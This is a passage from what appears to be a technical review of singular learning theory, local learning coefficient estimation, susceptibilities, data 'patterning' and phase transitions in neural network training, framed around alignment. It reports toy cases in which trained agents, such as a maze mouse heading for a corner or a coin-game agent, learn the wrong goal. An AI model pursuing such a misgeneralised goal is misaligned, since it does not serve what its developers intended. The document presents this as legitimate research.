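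A less formal argument connects the coefficient to quantisation, the practice of storing each weight with fewer bits. To keep the extra loss below ε, a network with d weights needs roughly (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight. For ε = 0.001, that is 5 bits in a regular model and 1 bit if λ is a tenth of d.

Urdshals and colleagues tested this prediction on Pythia, a family of public language models, in sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters. For many checkpoints saved during training, they found the coarsest quantisation that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Checkpoints with larger estimated coefficients needed finer quantisation, and over long stretches of training the relation was nearly linear, with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit). This is level 3 evidence that the estimates measure a real property of the models. It is weaker evidence for the theorem, because 0.5 is a large increase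 in loss for a theory about vanishing errors, the linear fits leave out some checkpoints, and the models' true coefficients are unknown.

### Skalse's critique

The best-known objection is that singular learning theory does not explain why neural networks generalise. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse (2023) argues that λ measures how much freedom the parameters have around a function, not how simple the function is. Whether greater freedom goes with simplicity depends on the parameter–function map, the rule that turns parameter settings into functions. Watanabe's theorems hold for a huge range of such maps, so they cannot show that neural networks have one that links the two.

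Skalse's example is a model with 15 parameters that learns polynomials of degree four, in which the coefficient of xᵏ is a product of k + 1 parameters. Skalse argued that a learner given the single point (1, 1) would prefer the curve x⁴ to simpler curves through it. The example does not quite work, because each of the five coefficients contributes 1/2 to λ whether the true function is x⁴ or the constant 1. λ is therefore 5/2 in both cases, and the multiplicity slightly favours the constant.

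A model with two parameters does make the point:

f(x) = a + (1 + b³)x⁴

Both x⁴ and the constant 1 pass through (1, 1). Near x⁴, where a and b are both zero, the error behaves like a² + b⁶, so λ is 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. Near the constant 1, where a = 1 and b = −1, the error is an ordinary quadratic bowl, so λ is 1. By this measure x⁴ is simpler than the constant 1, even though it is the more complicated function.

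Daniel Murfet, a leading researcher in the field, replied in the comments and largely agreed. Murfet separated two questions: how models with too many parameters can generalise at all, and why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. In Murfet's view the theory comes close to answering the first but is far from resolving the second. Its contribution there is to break the problem into parts, because one measure of average error on new data is approximately

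L₀ + (λ + ν)/n

where L₀ is roughly the best achievable loss and ν is a second geometric quantity, the singular fluctuation. Someone would still have to explain why networks trained on natural data have low values of all three. Murfet also accepted that some introductions to the theory could mislead readers on this point. The claim has proved durable, and the published summary of Hoogland's talk in September 2025 still opens with it.

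Other replies defended the link between λ and simplicity in neural networks. Hoogland argued that the polynomial has the same redundancy at every parameter setting, whereas a network's redundancy depends on the function it computes. For example, if a network's output is a chain of straight segments and two neighbouring segments line up, the joint between them can slide without changing the function, so a simpler function leaves the parameters freer. Another commenter imagined a four-neuron network learning from data generated by a three-neuron network. The spare neuron and one of the others can split a single neuron's contribution in any proportion, and this freedom, which a three-neuron learner lacks, lowers λ.

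Skalse accepted that low λ and simplicity almost certainly go together in neural networks, but regarded this as a separate fact, and the one that provides the explanation. Skalse argued that randomly chosen weights produce simple functions exponentially more often than complex ones, and that training picks roughly at random among the weights that fit the data. Foré answered in *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* that this account is also learning theory for singular models, even if it does not use λ. Both sides agree that the theorems are true and that somebody must study neural networks specifically, so they still disagree only about which tool to use.

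### Finite data

Skalse also objects that classical theory already guarantees that well-behaved learners generalise from unlimited data, and that the puzzle is why networks do well with little data. Vaintrob, in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, adds that the errors in Watanabe's formula could be enormous for a network with very many parameters and a realistic amount of data. The formula also describes exact singularities, but a real network's may be only approximate.

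Adding a faint bowl to the crossed lines, so that the error becomes a²b² + 0.000001(a² + b²), leaves a single best setting and makes the true λ equal to 1. At an allowed error of 0.0001, however, the near-optimal area is still about 0.22, almost the same as without the bowl. The area shrinks at the rate given by λ = 1 only when the allowed error falls below about a trillionth, which corresponds to more than a trillion samples. A learner with ten thousand samples would behave as if λ were 1/2. The exact limit is therefore a poor guide in this case, and an estimate made at the scale of the actual data would be better.

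Murfet answered that only experiments can show whether the large-n formulas apply. The formulas had worked surprisingly well at fairly small n in a toy network, but Murfet left open whether they would stay useful for language models.

A related worry is that networks that replace negative numbers with zero do not have real-analytic losses. Skalse accepts that smooth functions can approximate them, but doubts that singular points will dominate once the data are also finite. Even in the smooth example a²b², the near-optimal area concentrates slowly around the singular point at zero as the allowed error shrinks. The square where a and b are both within 0.1 of zero holds 18% of that area when the allowed error is 0.0001 and 42% when it is 0.000001.

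### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

Watanabe's theorems concern Bayesian learning, but engineers train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which is gradient descent on small random batches of data. Skalse considers this gap minor because the two behave alike in experiments. Murfet and Vaintrob think it is larger. Vaintrob argued in reply to Skalse that, if the gap were minor, nobody could explain why networks that could learn general arithmetic sometimes memorise instead.

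*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) measures the gap by comparing trained networks with random ones that fit the same data. The networks have roughly 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. Random guessing would almost never find a perfect fit, so the paper uses a random walk to estimate how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. With 30 training images of handwritten digits, the typical perfect fit for the base network scored 28.5% on new images, while networks trained by stochastic gradient descent scored 55.9%. With 600 training images, the figures were 75.0% and 81.7%.

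The gap between random fitting and training shrank in all six combinations of network and dataset as the number of images rose from 30 to 300, but it grew slightly in three of them between 300 and 600. Random fitting therefore approximates training fairly well on the larger datasets but badly on the smallest, where Skalse thinks the real puzzle lies. The networks were tiny, and their weights could take only two values, whereas ordinary networks use continuous weights.

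Theory suggests several reasons for a gap between training and the Bayesian posterior. *Phase Transitions in Attention*, a 2026 study of how one component of language models emerges, points out that noiseless gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum, while the posterior cannot. Adding suitable random noise at every step turns gradient descent into Langevin dynamics, which does sample from the posterior if it runs long enough. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, note that this would take unrealistically long for deep networks. They think real training probably does not sample from the posterior, though it may still choose among low-loss settings reasonably fairly.

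Some results narrow the gap between stochastic gradient descent and Bayesian learning under extra assumptions. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives conditions under which stochastic gradient descent samples from a tempered posterior, in which the data carry more or less weight than Bayes' rule would give them. This holds if steps are small, batches are much smaller than the dataset, and the noise is steady and equal in all directions. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) modelled the late stages of training as diffusion through a porous material, where some places are hard to reach. In this model, training settles locally into a tempered posterior adjusted for the places it can reach, and their experiments supported the model.

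In *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, Larsson (2026) studied how noise moves the parameters along the set of perfect fits after the loss has reached zero. For example, the loss a⁴b² is zero on the lines b = 0 and a = 0, whose learning coefficients are 1/2 and 1/4 respectively. If the parameters start on the line b = 0, the valley around them widens towards the point where the lines cross, so noise pulls them towards that point with strength 2/|a|, which grows without limit as a approaches zero. Once they reach the line a = 0, which is the more singular of the two, they stay on it.

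Larsson derived a motion of this kind for general real-analytic losses but did not prove that the noisy process converges to it. The noise must also be equally strong in all directions, whereas the noise in ordinary training comes from the choice of batch and disappears where a network fits every example perfectly. Larsson's learner responds to the loss on one fixed dataset, but Watanabe's theorems concern the average loss over the distribution that the data come from.

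Experiments give some support for applying the theory to ordinary training. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe small transformers, the type of network behind language models, trained on regression problems. Training first approached a general solution with a lower estimated coefficient and later moved to one that memorised the training problems, in the order that nL + λ log n predicts. In this case the simpler, general solution was the one people would want. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) treats the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models and its link to stages in ordinary training as a conjecture. Levine lists the link between Bayesian learning and ordinary training as an open problem even for a chain of purely linear layers, where both have explicit formulas.

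Researchers can still use the geometry without settling the question. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) follows an approach in which researchers train a network as usual, treat the neighbourhood of the resulting parameters as one region of a Bayesian model, and sample around those parameters. They can then measure how singular the trained solution is, but they cannot predict which solution training will reach.

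## Measuring trained networks with singular learning theory

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures the solution that training reached. It is the exponent λ from the volume law, calculated only for the parameter settings around that solution. Developmental interpretability is the practice of tracking such measurements during training to see a network's internal structure form. Timaeus and its collaborators have done most of this work.

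### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can measure volumes directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, instead disturb the trained parameters many times and record how much the loss rises. If many nearby settings work almost as well, the loss rises little and the estimate is low. The procedure has six steps:

1. Start at the trained parameters w* and record their loss on the n training examples.
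2. Take a small step downhill on a random batch of examples, as in ordinary training, with the slope multiplied by nβ, where β = 1/log n.
3. Add a pull of strength γ back towards w*, so that the parameters stay near the solution.
4. Add random noise to every parameter.
5. Repeat thousands of times, discard the early steps, and average the loss over the rest.
6. Subtract the loss at w* and multiply the difference by nβ.

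With step size ε, each update is

w ← w − (ε/2)[nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + noise of variance ε

and the estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss − loss at w*).

With a million training examples, nβ is about 72,000. If the disturbed network's loss is on average 0.001 higher than the trained network's, the estimated LLC is about 72.

Multiplying by nβ works because of the volume law. If we ignore the pull, the sampler visits a setting whose loss is x above the minimum with probability proportional to e^(−nβx), and the volume of settings below that level grows like x^λ. The average excess loss is therefore λ/(nβ). For example, in the bowl a² + b², a² and b² each average 1/(2nβ), so the average excess is 1/(nβ) and the estimate is 1, the bowl's true coefficient.

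Researchers must tune several settings by hand, of which Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important. If it is too small, the sampler doesn't spread out in the time available and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors raise the estimate or make the calculation diverge. The strength of the pull also needs a compromise. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) set it so that the sampler could cover the valley around the solution without entering a neighbouring one. Too strong a pull hides the shape of the loss. Too weak a pull can let the sampler find a lower loss than it started with, which may produce a negative estimate even though a true coefficient is always positive.

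Researchers often choose even nβ themselves instead of using the formula n/log n. For 100,000 examples the formula gives about 8,700, but the language-model experiments in *Patterning* used 30. At such a low value, the sampler can move to points with much higher loss, so it measures the valley more coarsely than the definition, where the allowed error goes to zero.

Researchers can check the method on deep linear networks, which are chains of matrices with no nonlinear function between them, because a theorem by Miki Aoyagi gives their exact learning coefficients. Lau and colleagues ran 545 tests on random networks with about a thousand to 100 million parameters, and the estimates closely followed the true values. The conditions were favourable because the data came from a network of the same kind, which made the problem realisable, and the researchers tuned the sampler separately for different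 sizes. The estimates also rely on an unproved conjecture that, for a suitable γ, the pull gives the same coefficient as a sharp boundary around the solution. Nobody knows the true values for ordinary networks, so researchers compare estimates between similar networks and put little weight on any single number.

Researchers do not fully understand why the sampler works in large networks. The usual proofs that such samplers converge require the slope of the loss to grow at most linearly with distance. The loss w⁴ breaks this condition because its slope is 4w³. Gradient steps of size 0.1 take w from 3 to −7.8 and then to 182, although a step from 0.5 moves it safely to 0.45. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, showed that the loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so the usual guarantees do not apply to networks with two or more layers.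 A sampler that stays near the solution avoids the steepest slopes, but explaining why it works there remains an open theoretical problem. Hitchcock and Hoogland also tested five samplers on networks with up to about 100 million parameters, and the most accurate one adjusted each parameter's step to the recent size of its slopes.

Lau and colleagues also applied the estimator to ResNet18, a standard image classifier. Larger training steps, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower LLCs and higher accuracy on new images, even among networks whose training loss had fallen to zero. The LLC could therefore distinguish networks that the training loss could not. But testing the networks on held-out images also distinguishes them, with far less computation. The experiment did not examine behaviour on unfamiliar kinds of input.

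The LLC has a clearer advantage over simple measures of the loss's curvature. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones can change the curvature without changing what the network does. Lau and colleagues proved that the exact LLC stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates that preserves the loss.

### Watching a network learn in stages

If training trades simplicity for accuracy, the LLC should rise as the loss falls. Researchers first saw this pattern in small autoencoders, networks that compress their inputs and then reconstruct them. The loss fell in steps while the estimated LLC rose. Some of these researchers proposed that each sudden change in ordinary training corresponds to a phase transition in the Bayesian posterior.

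Hoogland and others then studied a two-layer transformer with about three million parameters, trained for 50,000 steps on a public collection of text. Each layer had eight attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. According to Lau and colleagues, the estimated LLC could detect transitions in how the network developed in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text.

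Researchers who already know which ability to look for can test for it directly at each checkpoint. The LLC could be more useful for finding changes that nobody thought to test for, but it is defined at a local minimum, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss, and a half-trained network may be far from one. Levine points out that training can linger near a saddle, a point with some downhill directions, where the usual volume does not shrink to zero. Finding the right quantity to measure there is an open problem.

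*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, by Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, provides the clearest example of training stages that bear on alignment. It extends singular learning theory to agents trained with rewards. Unlike ordinary predictors, these agents receive a score instead of a correct answer, and their data depend on their own earlier actions. The extension replaces the loss with regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward, and reweights each recorded attempt by how likely the policy being assessed is to produce it.

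Elliott and colleagues proved a version of Watanabe's formula for this idealised learner, whose leading terms are nG + λ log n, where G is the regret. Their proof requires that no attempt can earn more than the best expected reward from its starting point. This condition holds if actions have predictable results and the network can represent a perfect policy, but it can fail in a game of chance, where a lucky player may earn more than the best expected reward. The theorem is a level 1 result.

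They tested its predictions on a simplified version of the maze with a mouse and cheese, an open grid of 11 by 11 cells. In 40% of training episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it was equally likely to be in any cell. The agent's behaviour changed in fairly sudden steps, and its regret fell at each one. Across 25 training runs, the LLC estimates were:

| Stage | What the mouse does | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
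|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, collecting cheese that lies on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Goes to the cheese wherever it is | 329 | 85 |

A developer who stopped training at stage 2 would have a mouse with the wrong goal. The theory explains this by the same trade-off between accuracy and simplicity, with regret in place of loss. Unlike in the coin game, the training episodes here distinguish the two goals, and the right one earns more reward.

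The researchers could identify these stages without the LLC. The grid has only 14,520 possible states, so they could calculate the regret exactly and compare the mouse's moves with each policy. The LLC did add information late in stage 3, when it drifted down while behaviour hardly changed. This suggests that the network's representation of the same policy was becoming simpler.

The sequence of stages also varied. The researchers tried twelve combinations of two settings, the share of episodes with randomly placed cheese and the discount on delayed rewards. In two of the combinations, the mouse always skipped stage 2. The results are at level 2.

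### Looking at the parts

A single LLC for a whole network does not show where a change happened. To estimate a refined LLC, the sampler varies only one part of the network, such as an attention head, while the other weights stay fixed. George Wang and colleagues measured refined LLCs for the heads of the three-million-parameter transformer and saw the heads take on different roles during training. They also found a circuit for multigrams, which are sets of tokens that tend to occur together.

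Some of these heads are easy to find without refined LLCs. An induction head, for example, helps a network continue a repeated phrase. If "the cat" appeared earlier and "the" appears again, the head helps predict "cat". Researchers can find one by giving the network repeated text and checking whether the head attends to the token that followed the current one last time. The multigram circuit is better evidence that refined LLCs are useful, because earlier work had not identified it, though neither discovery concerned an alignment failure.

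In *Structural Inference* (2025), Baker, Wang and colleagues asked how each part of a network would respond to a change in the training data. They call this response a susceptibility, a term from physics, where it can mean how much a material's magnetism changes in an applied magnetic field. In a network, the change is slightly more emphasis on one token in its context, and the response is the change in how freely a part's weights can vary.

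Nobody has to retrain the network to estimate this. The sampler varies the weights of one head and records two numbers at each step: how far the loss on all text is above its trained value, and how far the loss on the chosen token is above the average loss. The susceptibility is minus the covariance of the two, which measures how closely they rise and fall together. Suppose the sampler spends equal time at two settings of a head:

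- at one setting the overall loss is up by 0.01 and the token's loss is 1.0 above average;
- at the other the overall loss is up by 0.03 and the token's loss is 1.4 above average.

The covariance is 0.026 − 0.02 × 1.2 = 0.002, so the susceptibility is −0.002. The model predicts the token worst where it predicts the text as a whole worst, so giving the token extra weight would keep the head closer to its trained setting.

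Baker and colleagues applied this to the same three-million-parameter transformer. Each token in its context gets 16 susceptibilities, one for each head, and the patterns in these values separated the induction circuit from the rest of the network. The signal is faint in the raw numbers. According to *Patterning*, the main direction of variation accounts for about 96% of the differences between tokens, and the direction linked to induction for about 2%. Rescaling the numbers for each head makes the separation much clearer.

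In *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), Gordon and colleagues used susceptibilities to search for patterns without naming them in advance. They grouped tokens that had similar effects on the parts of Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, and found 510 clusters that people could interpret. In every Pythia model tested, up to 1.4 billion parameters, the tokens in a cluster were closer to one another than those in a random group.

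Searching the larger models from scratch found only 241 to 358 clusters, although a larger model presumably responds to more patterns. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling becomes harder and distances become noisier as the number of parameters grows, and that the extra patterns may blur the clusters.

Sparse autoencoders, which pick out concepts from a network's internal activity, are a simpler way to do such a search. About half of the 510 clusters matched features that a sparse autoencoder had found in Pythia-70M. This suggests that both methods detect something real, and that a sparse autoencoder alone would have found much of the same structure. The other half could be new structure or errors, and the count alone is not enough to tell which.

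Timaeus's April 2026 report, *Spectroscopy at scale*, describes the largest search so far, on a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. Levine writes that related estimators have found tens of thousands of candidate structures in the model. These results reach level 3 as measurements, but the structures are only candidates. A group of tokens with similar effects shows that the model responds to some pattern they share. To show that the pattern controls the model's behaviour, researchers would have to alter the corresponding part of the model and see the behaviour change. A developer also could not tell from a list of tens of thousands of patterns which of them, if any, would lead to dishonest or dangerous behaviour.

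### Choosing data to build a structure

Susceptibilities predict how a change in the data will alter a network, so researchers can also use them in reverse. They choose the internal change they want and calculate which data should produce it. Wang and Murfet call this patterning. If h lists small changes in the weight given to each training example, and χ is the table of susceptibilities, then the expected changes in the chosen measurements are approximately

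dμ = χh.

There are usually many more examples than measurements, so many choices of h would produce the same result. Wang and Murfet choose the smallest, which they compute with the pseudoinverse, a standard matrix operation.

They first tried to control the induction circuit in the three-million-parameter transformer. They scored each token by how strongly it engaged the circuit, then trained new networks with the highest-scoring tokens given zero, one, two or four times their normal weight, using four networks for each weight. Induction heads almost entirely failed to form at zero weight. When the weight was four times normal, the heads formed earlier, and networks often had three instead of one or two.

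The effect was in the predicted direction, but it extended beyond the circuit. Removing these tokens also changed how the network responded to word endings, numbers and opening brackets. In the runs that Wang and Murfet compared, every reweighted network did worse on the original text than a normally trained one.

A simpler method might have worked here, because the high-scoring tokens largely coincide with repeated pairs of tokens, which a short program can find. Calculating the scores took about 500 times as much computation as training the network. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to improve in larger models, because the computation needed for training grows faster with model size than the computation needed to measure one set of parts. They also suggest training a second model to predict the scores.

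Wang and Murfet also changed a network's structure without using susceptibilities to choose the data. Earlier work had found that the network arranges space characters by how many spaces come before them. This arrangement broke down when they shortened long runs of spaces in the training text, and a similar arrangement for closing braces appeared when they added long runs of those. Someone who already knows which pattern to change can therefore edit the data by hand.

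Their other main experiment is closer to the problem of the coin agent. They trained small transformers to decide whether a string of brackets was correctly nested, as "(()())" is. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not correctly nested. A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just comparing the two counts. Testing it on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned.

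Wang and Murfet looked for training examples that would make one rule more complex for the network to represent, so that the network would be less likely to learn it. They took three existing networks that checked nesting and three that counted, and measured how each of 1,024 training examples would affect the LLCs of the two solutions. The examples that most raised the LLC of nesting relative to that of counting were "almost nested" strings, which were correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. The examples at the other extreme were "almost equal" strings, whose counts differed by two and whose closing brackets tended to come too early.

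They then made more strings of both kinds and used each kind to replace part of the training data. Both rules still gave the right answer on every example. They trained 100 networks on each version and tested them on the strings left out of training, where a network that checks nesting scores near 100% and one that counts scores near zero:

- with the original data, the average score was 31%;
- with extra "almost nested" strings it was 0.4%, and all 100 networks learned to count;
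- with extra "almost equal" strings it was 49.7%.

This goes beyond the fix for the coin agent because the choice of data changed which rule the networks learned even though no training example distinguished the two.

Steering towards counting worked almost perfectly, but steering towards nesting, the rule a developer would want, raised the average score only to about a half. The "almost equal" strings were meant to favour nesting by raising the LLC of counting, but did so by lowering the LLCs of both solutions, and that of nesting more. Wang and Murfet suggest that their changes to the data may have been too large for a theory that deals with very small changes. In the "almost nested" data, for example, they replaced more than a third of the incorrect strings.

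The method also needed information that a developer may not have. Wang and Murfet picked networks that had learned each rule by scoring them on the strings left out of training. Anyone with enough of those strings could add them to the training data, labelled as incorrect. Wang and Murfet also did not compare susceptibilities with an easier way of choosing examples, such as adding ordinary near misses. Patterning would be more useful to a developer who has examples of both good and bad models but cannot write training cases that separate them.

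Both experiments are at level 2. The studies of training stages, refined LLCs and susceptibilities all used the same small transformer, so they also provide less independent evidence about induction than studies of different models would.

Wang and Murfet hope that developers will eventually be able to require that no part of a model respond to patterns of deception in its data. Their equation could then help developers choose which data to change, but someone would first have to identify those patterns. Wang and Murfet also acknowledge that the link between these internal measurements and safe behaviour needs further study.

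## Statistical physics: why networks learn in stages

The LLC can show that a network has entered a new stage, but it does not predict when the next one will begin. Physicists have long studied a similar problem. A litre of gas has too many molecules to track, yet its pressure follows a simple law because the differences between molecules average out. Physicists derive such laws by assuming infinitely many particles, and the results hold closely for real gases. Physicists can also explain why water suddenly freezes when its temperature falls gradually.

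Bayesian learning has the same mathematical form as statistical physics. In a physical system at temperature T, a state with energy E has a probability proportional to e^(−E/T), the Boltzmann distribution. The posterior probability of a parameter setting is proportional to its prior times e^(−nL), where nL is its total surprise on n training examples. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework*, matches surprise to energy and random data to random forces between particles. Watanabe also warns that networks with complicated singularities may have no infinite-size limit, in which case the physicists' usual shortcut of taking that limit would fail.

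### A network with an exact solution

The clearest account of stages comes from deep linear networks, the chains of matrices that researchers used to check the LLC estimator. Such a chain can compute only what a single matrix can, but its training is complicated because the loss depends on products of weights. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved the case of two matrices in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

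The analysis starts from the table of correlations between inputs and correct outputs. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits this table into independent patterns called modes. Each mode links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs, with a strength s. In a table of animals and their traits, a strong mode might link birds with wings and feathers, and a weaker one might link penguins with swimming.

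Each mode then behaves like the two-weight network abx from the earlier example, learning to output sx. Its error is (s − ab)²/2, so gradient descent in very small steps changes the weights at the rates

τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

where τ sets the unit of time. If the weights start equal, they stay equal, and the strength learned so far, u = ab, obeys

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u).

Learning is slow at first because neither weight has much effect while the other is near zero. It speeds up as u grows and stops when u reaches s. From a starting value u₀, the mode reaches half its final height at time

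t = (τ/2s) log((s − u₀)/u₀).

With τ = 1 and u₀ = 0.001, a mode of strength 1 reaches half its final strength at time 3.45, and a mode of strength 0.5 does so at time 6.21. The loss, which is the sum of the squared errors, starts at about 1.25, drops towards 0.25 as the network learns the strong mode, and then falls to zero as it learns the weak one. The two rises overlap a little. If u₀ is one millionth, the times become 6.91 and 13.12, but each rise takes as long as before, so the loss has a clear plateau near 0.25 between them.

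The solution is exact only if the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance and the starting weights line up with the modes. In simulations by Saxe and colleagues, linear networks that started from small random weights still followed the solution closely. A network with a smooth nonlinear activation function also followed it on the same task, although Saxe and colleagues expected that agreement to depend on the problem. The result is a level 1 theorem with some level 2 support.

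Each plateau lies near a saddle. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, conjectured that training from very small weights passes a series of saddles, each with more modes than the last, and proved this for the path between the first two. For two-layer linear networks, a theorem in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) shows that the time spent near each saddle grows with the logarithm of 1/ρ, where ρ is the scale of the starting weights, but the move to the next saddle takes about the same time whatever ρ is.

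These results describe smooth gradient descent, but engineers train networks on small random batches. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, found that the resulting noise does not fundamentally change the sequence of stages. The noise along a mode peaks before the network has fully learned that mode, so the noise carries information about progress. They also found that training settles into an approximate Boltzmann distribution if the training labels contain random errors, but not if they are clean, so even in this simple model stochastic gradient descent resembles Bayesian learning only under some conditions.

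### Opposing staircases

Singular learning theory suggests that the learning coefficient rises as the loss falls, and linear networks seem ideal for proving this. For a network of two 3×3 matrices, the exact coefficient is 3.5 if the true map has no modes, 4 if it has one, and 4.5 if it has two or three.

These values assume that the network has reached a best fit. A network that has learned only one mode of a three-mode task is at a saddle point, where the usual definition of the coefficient does not apply.

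Levine calls the resulting open problem "opposing staircases". Solving it requires defining the right quantity at a saddle, calculating it for each step of a deep linear network, and proving or refuting that it rises whenever the loss drops. One candidate quantity uses only the parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below.

Levine suggests running the LLC estimator along a simulated staircase as a first check. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) had already described such an experiment, on linear networks with five inputs and five outputs. This check cannot settle the problem, because nobody has established what the estimator measures at a saddle.

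### Leap complexity

Nonlinear networks also learn in stages. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (2025) identifies the same mechanism in several architectures, including convolutional networks and a simplified form of attention. At one plateau, the network computes a function that a single unit could compute, and then it learns one that needs two units.

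Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, studied how long each plateau lasts. Suppose a network receives 100 inputs, each +1 or −1 at random, and the correct output is the product of four of them, z₁z₂z₃z₄. Knowing any three of the four tells you nothing about the product, so early training gives almost no signal about which inputs matter. The task is much easier if the correct output is

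z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄

because the first term reveals z₁, and a network that already uses z₁ can then pick up z₂ from the second term, and so on.

The leap measures this difference. It is the largest number of new variables that any term adds when the terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. The leap is 4 for the single product and 1 for the sum. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that with d inputs and a leap of k, training takes about d^(k−1) steps, or about d steps if k is 1. With 100 inputs, that is a million steps for the single product and 100 for the sum, ignoring constants and logarithms. Adding the term z₁z₂ to the single product would cut its leap to 2 and the number of steps to about 100.

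In one simulation with 100 inputs, the terms were products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 variables, each including all the variables in the one before. A network of 300 neurons learned them one after another, with plateaus in between, as the theory predicts. The proof covers less than the conjecture, since it applies only to two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs, a restricted class of targets and a modified form of training that uses a new example at every step. It also shows the saddle-to-saddle pattern only when the leaps grow during training.

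Leap complexity suggests one way a network could acquire the wrong goal. If a shortcut depends on one input and the intended rule depends on a product of several, training should find the shortcut first. If the shortcut already gives the right answer on every training example, as "move right" did in the coin game, no error remains to drive learning of the intended rule. This argument goes beyond what Abbe and colleagues proved, because they assumed independent inputs, while the coin and the end of the level always appeared together.

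### Grokking as a phase transition

The essay *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* attributes most of the risk from AI to sudden, undesired changes in a model's values, capabilities or behaviour.

Grokking is the most studied sudden change in small networks. For example, a network trained on part of the addition table for a clock with p hours soon gets every training sum right but fails on the rest. Much later, it abruptly starts getting those right too, because it has learned a general method built from sine and cosine waves. Training loss is already low before this jump in accuracy, whereas in a staircase it falls in steps.

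There are two main kinds of phase transition. Freezing is first-order, meaning that the system jumps from one state to another when the second becomes more stable. The other kind is continuous, as when a heated magnet gradually loses its magnetism until none is left at a definite temperature. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, analysed two-layer networks mathematically and concluded that grokking corresponds to the first-order kind. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes their mechanism as two solutions exchanging stability as training time or the penalty on complicated solutions increases. The Bayesian competition between a simple solution and an accurate one has the same structure.

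*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that physicists call a change a phase transition only if it becomes sharper as the system grows, in a quantity linked to the mechanism, so a steep curve alone is not enough. Test accuracy is a poor choice of quantity because it is what needs explaining.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*. They treated the clock size p as the size of the system and trained the same transformer design on 13 prime values of p up to 251, then on six from 149 to 397. They varied the share of the addition table in the training data and ran each setting 50 times. They measured how concentrated the network's internal activity was in its five main directions of variation, rather than its accuracy. The measure is the logarithm of the ratio between the variance in those five directions and the variance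 in all the others, so if the five hold 90% of the variance, it is log 9, or about 2.2.

The change from spread-out to concentrated activity became sharper as p grew. Physicists use a particular statistic to locate transitions, and its curves for different clock sizes crossed near the same share of the table, about 39% in the first set of runs and 42% in the second. The variation between runs also kept growing with p, and a power law fitted this growth clearly better than a curve that levels off.

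This is good level 2 evidence for a phase transition in what the network finally learns as the amount of data varies. We can infer little from it about the late jump during training, because Bi and colleagues measured the networks in their final state. They also compared the power law with only one smooth alternative. The kind of transition is still unclear, because the two largest clocks showed a sign of a first-order transition, but the runs did not split into two groups, as they should if two states were competing.

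### Infinitely wide networks and muP

Theorists also simplify networks by letting the number of neurons in each layer (the width) go to infinity. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes two outcomes, depending on how the weights shrink as the width grows. With the usual scaling, each weight hardly moves, because many tiny changes together are enough to alter the output. Researchers can solve this "lazy" regime almost exactly, but the network never learns new internal features. If the final layer's weights shrink in proportion to 1/width instead of 1/√width, the earlier layers have to change more, and the network does learn features.

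These limits answer one alignment question in a toy case. Levine reports that in the one-dimensional coin game, whether an infinitely wide network moves right or goes to the coin depends on how the game encodes positions as numbers. The random starting weights make no difference if training converges as the theory assumes.

Their main practical product is muP, short for maximal update parameterisation. Developers must choose a step size for training, and with ordinary scaling the best choice gets smaller as networks get wider. A step size that works on a small model can therefore fail on a large one. In muP, the step size for each kind of weight is a constant multiplied by a power of the width. The powers are chosen to keep features changing at a useful rate at any width. In tests on transformers, the best constant stayed nearly the same across widths.

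Developers can therefore tune a small model and reuse the settings on a large one. If training the small model takes 1% as much compute, trying 20 settings on it takes a fifth of the compute of one full training run, instead of 20 full runs. The theory does not yet fully explain why this works so well at the widths developers use, which are much smaller than their datasets.

Because muP changed how developers train large models, it reaches level 4. But it makes those models cheaper to build without helping to align them, which supports the worry that a successful theory of learning will speed up AI development.

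### Renormalisation

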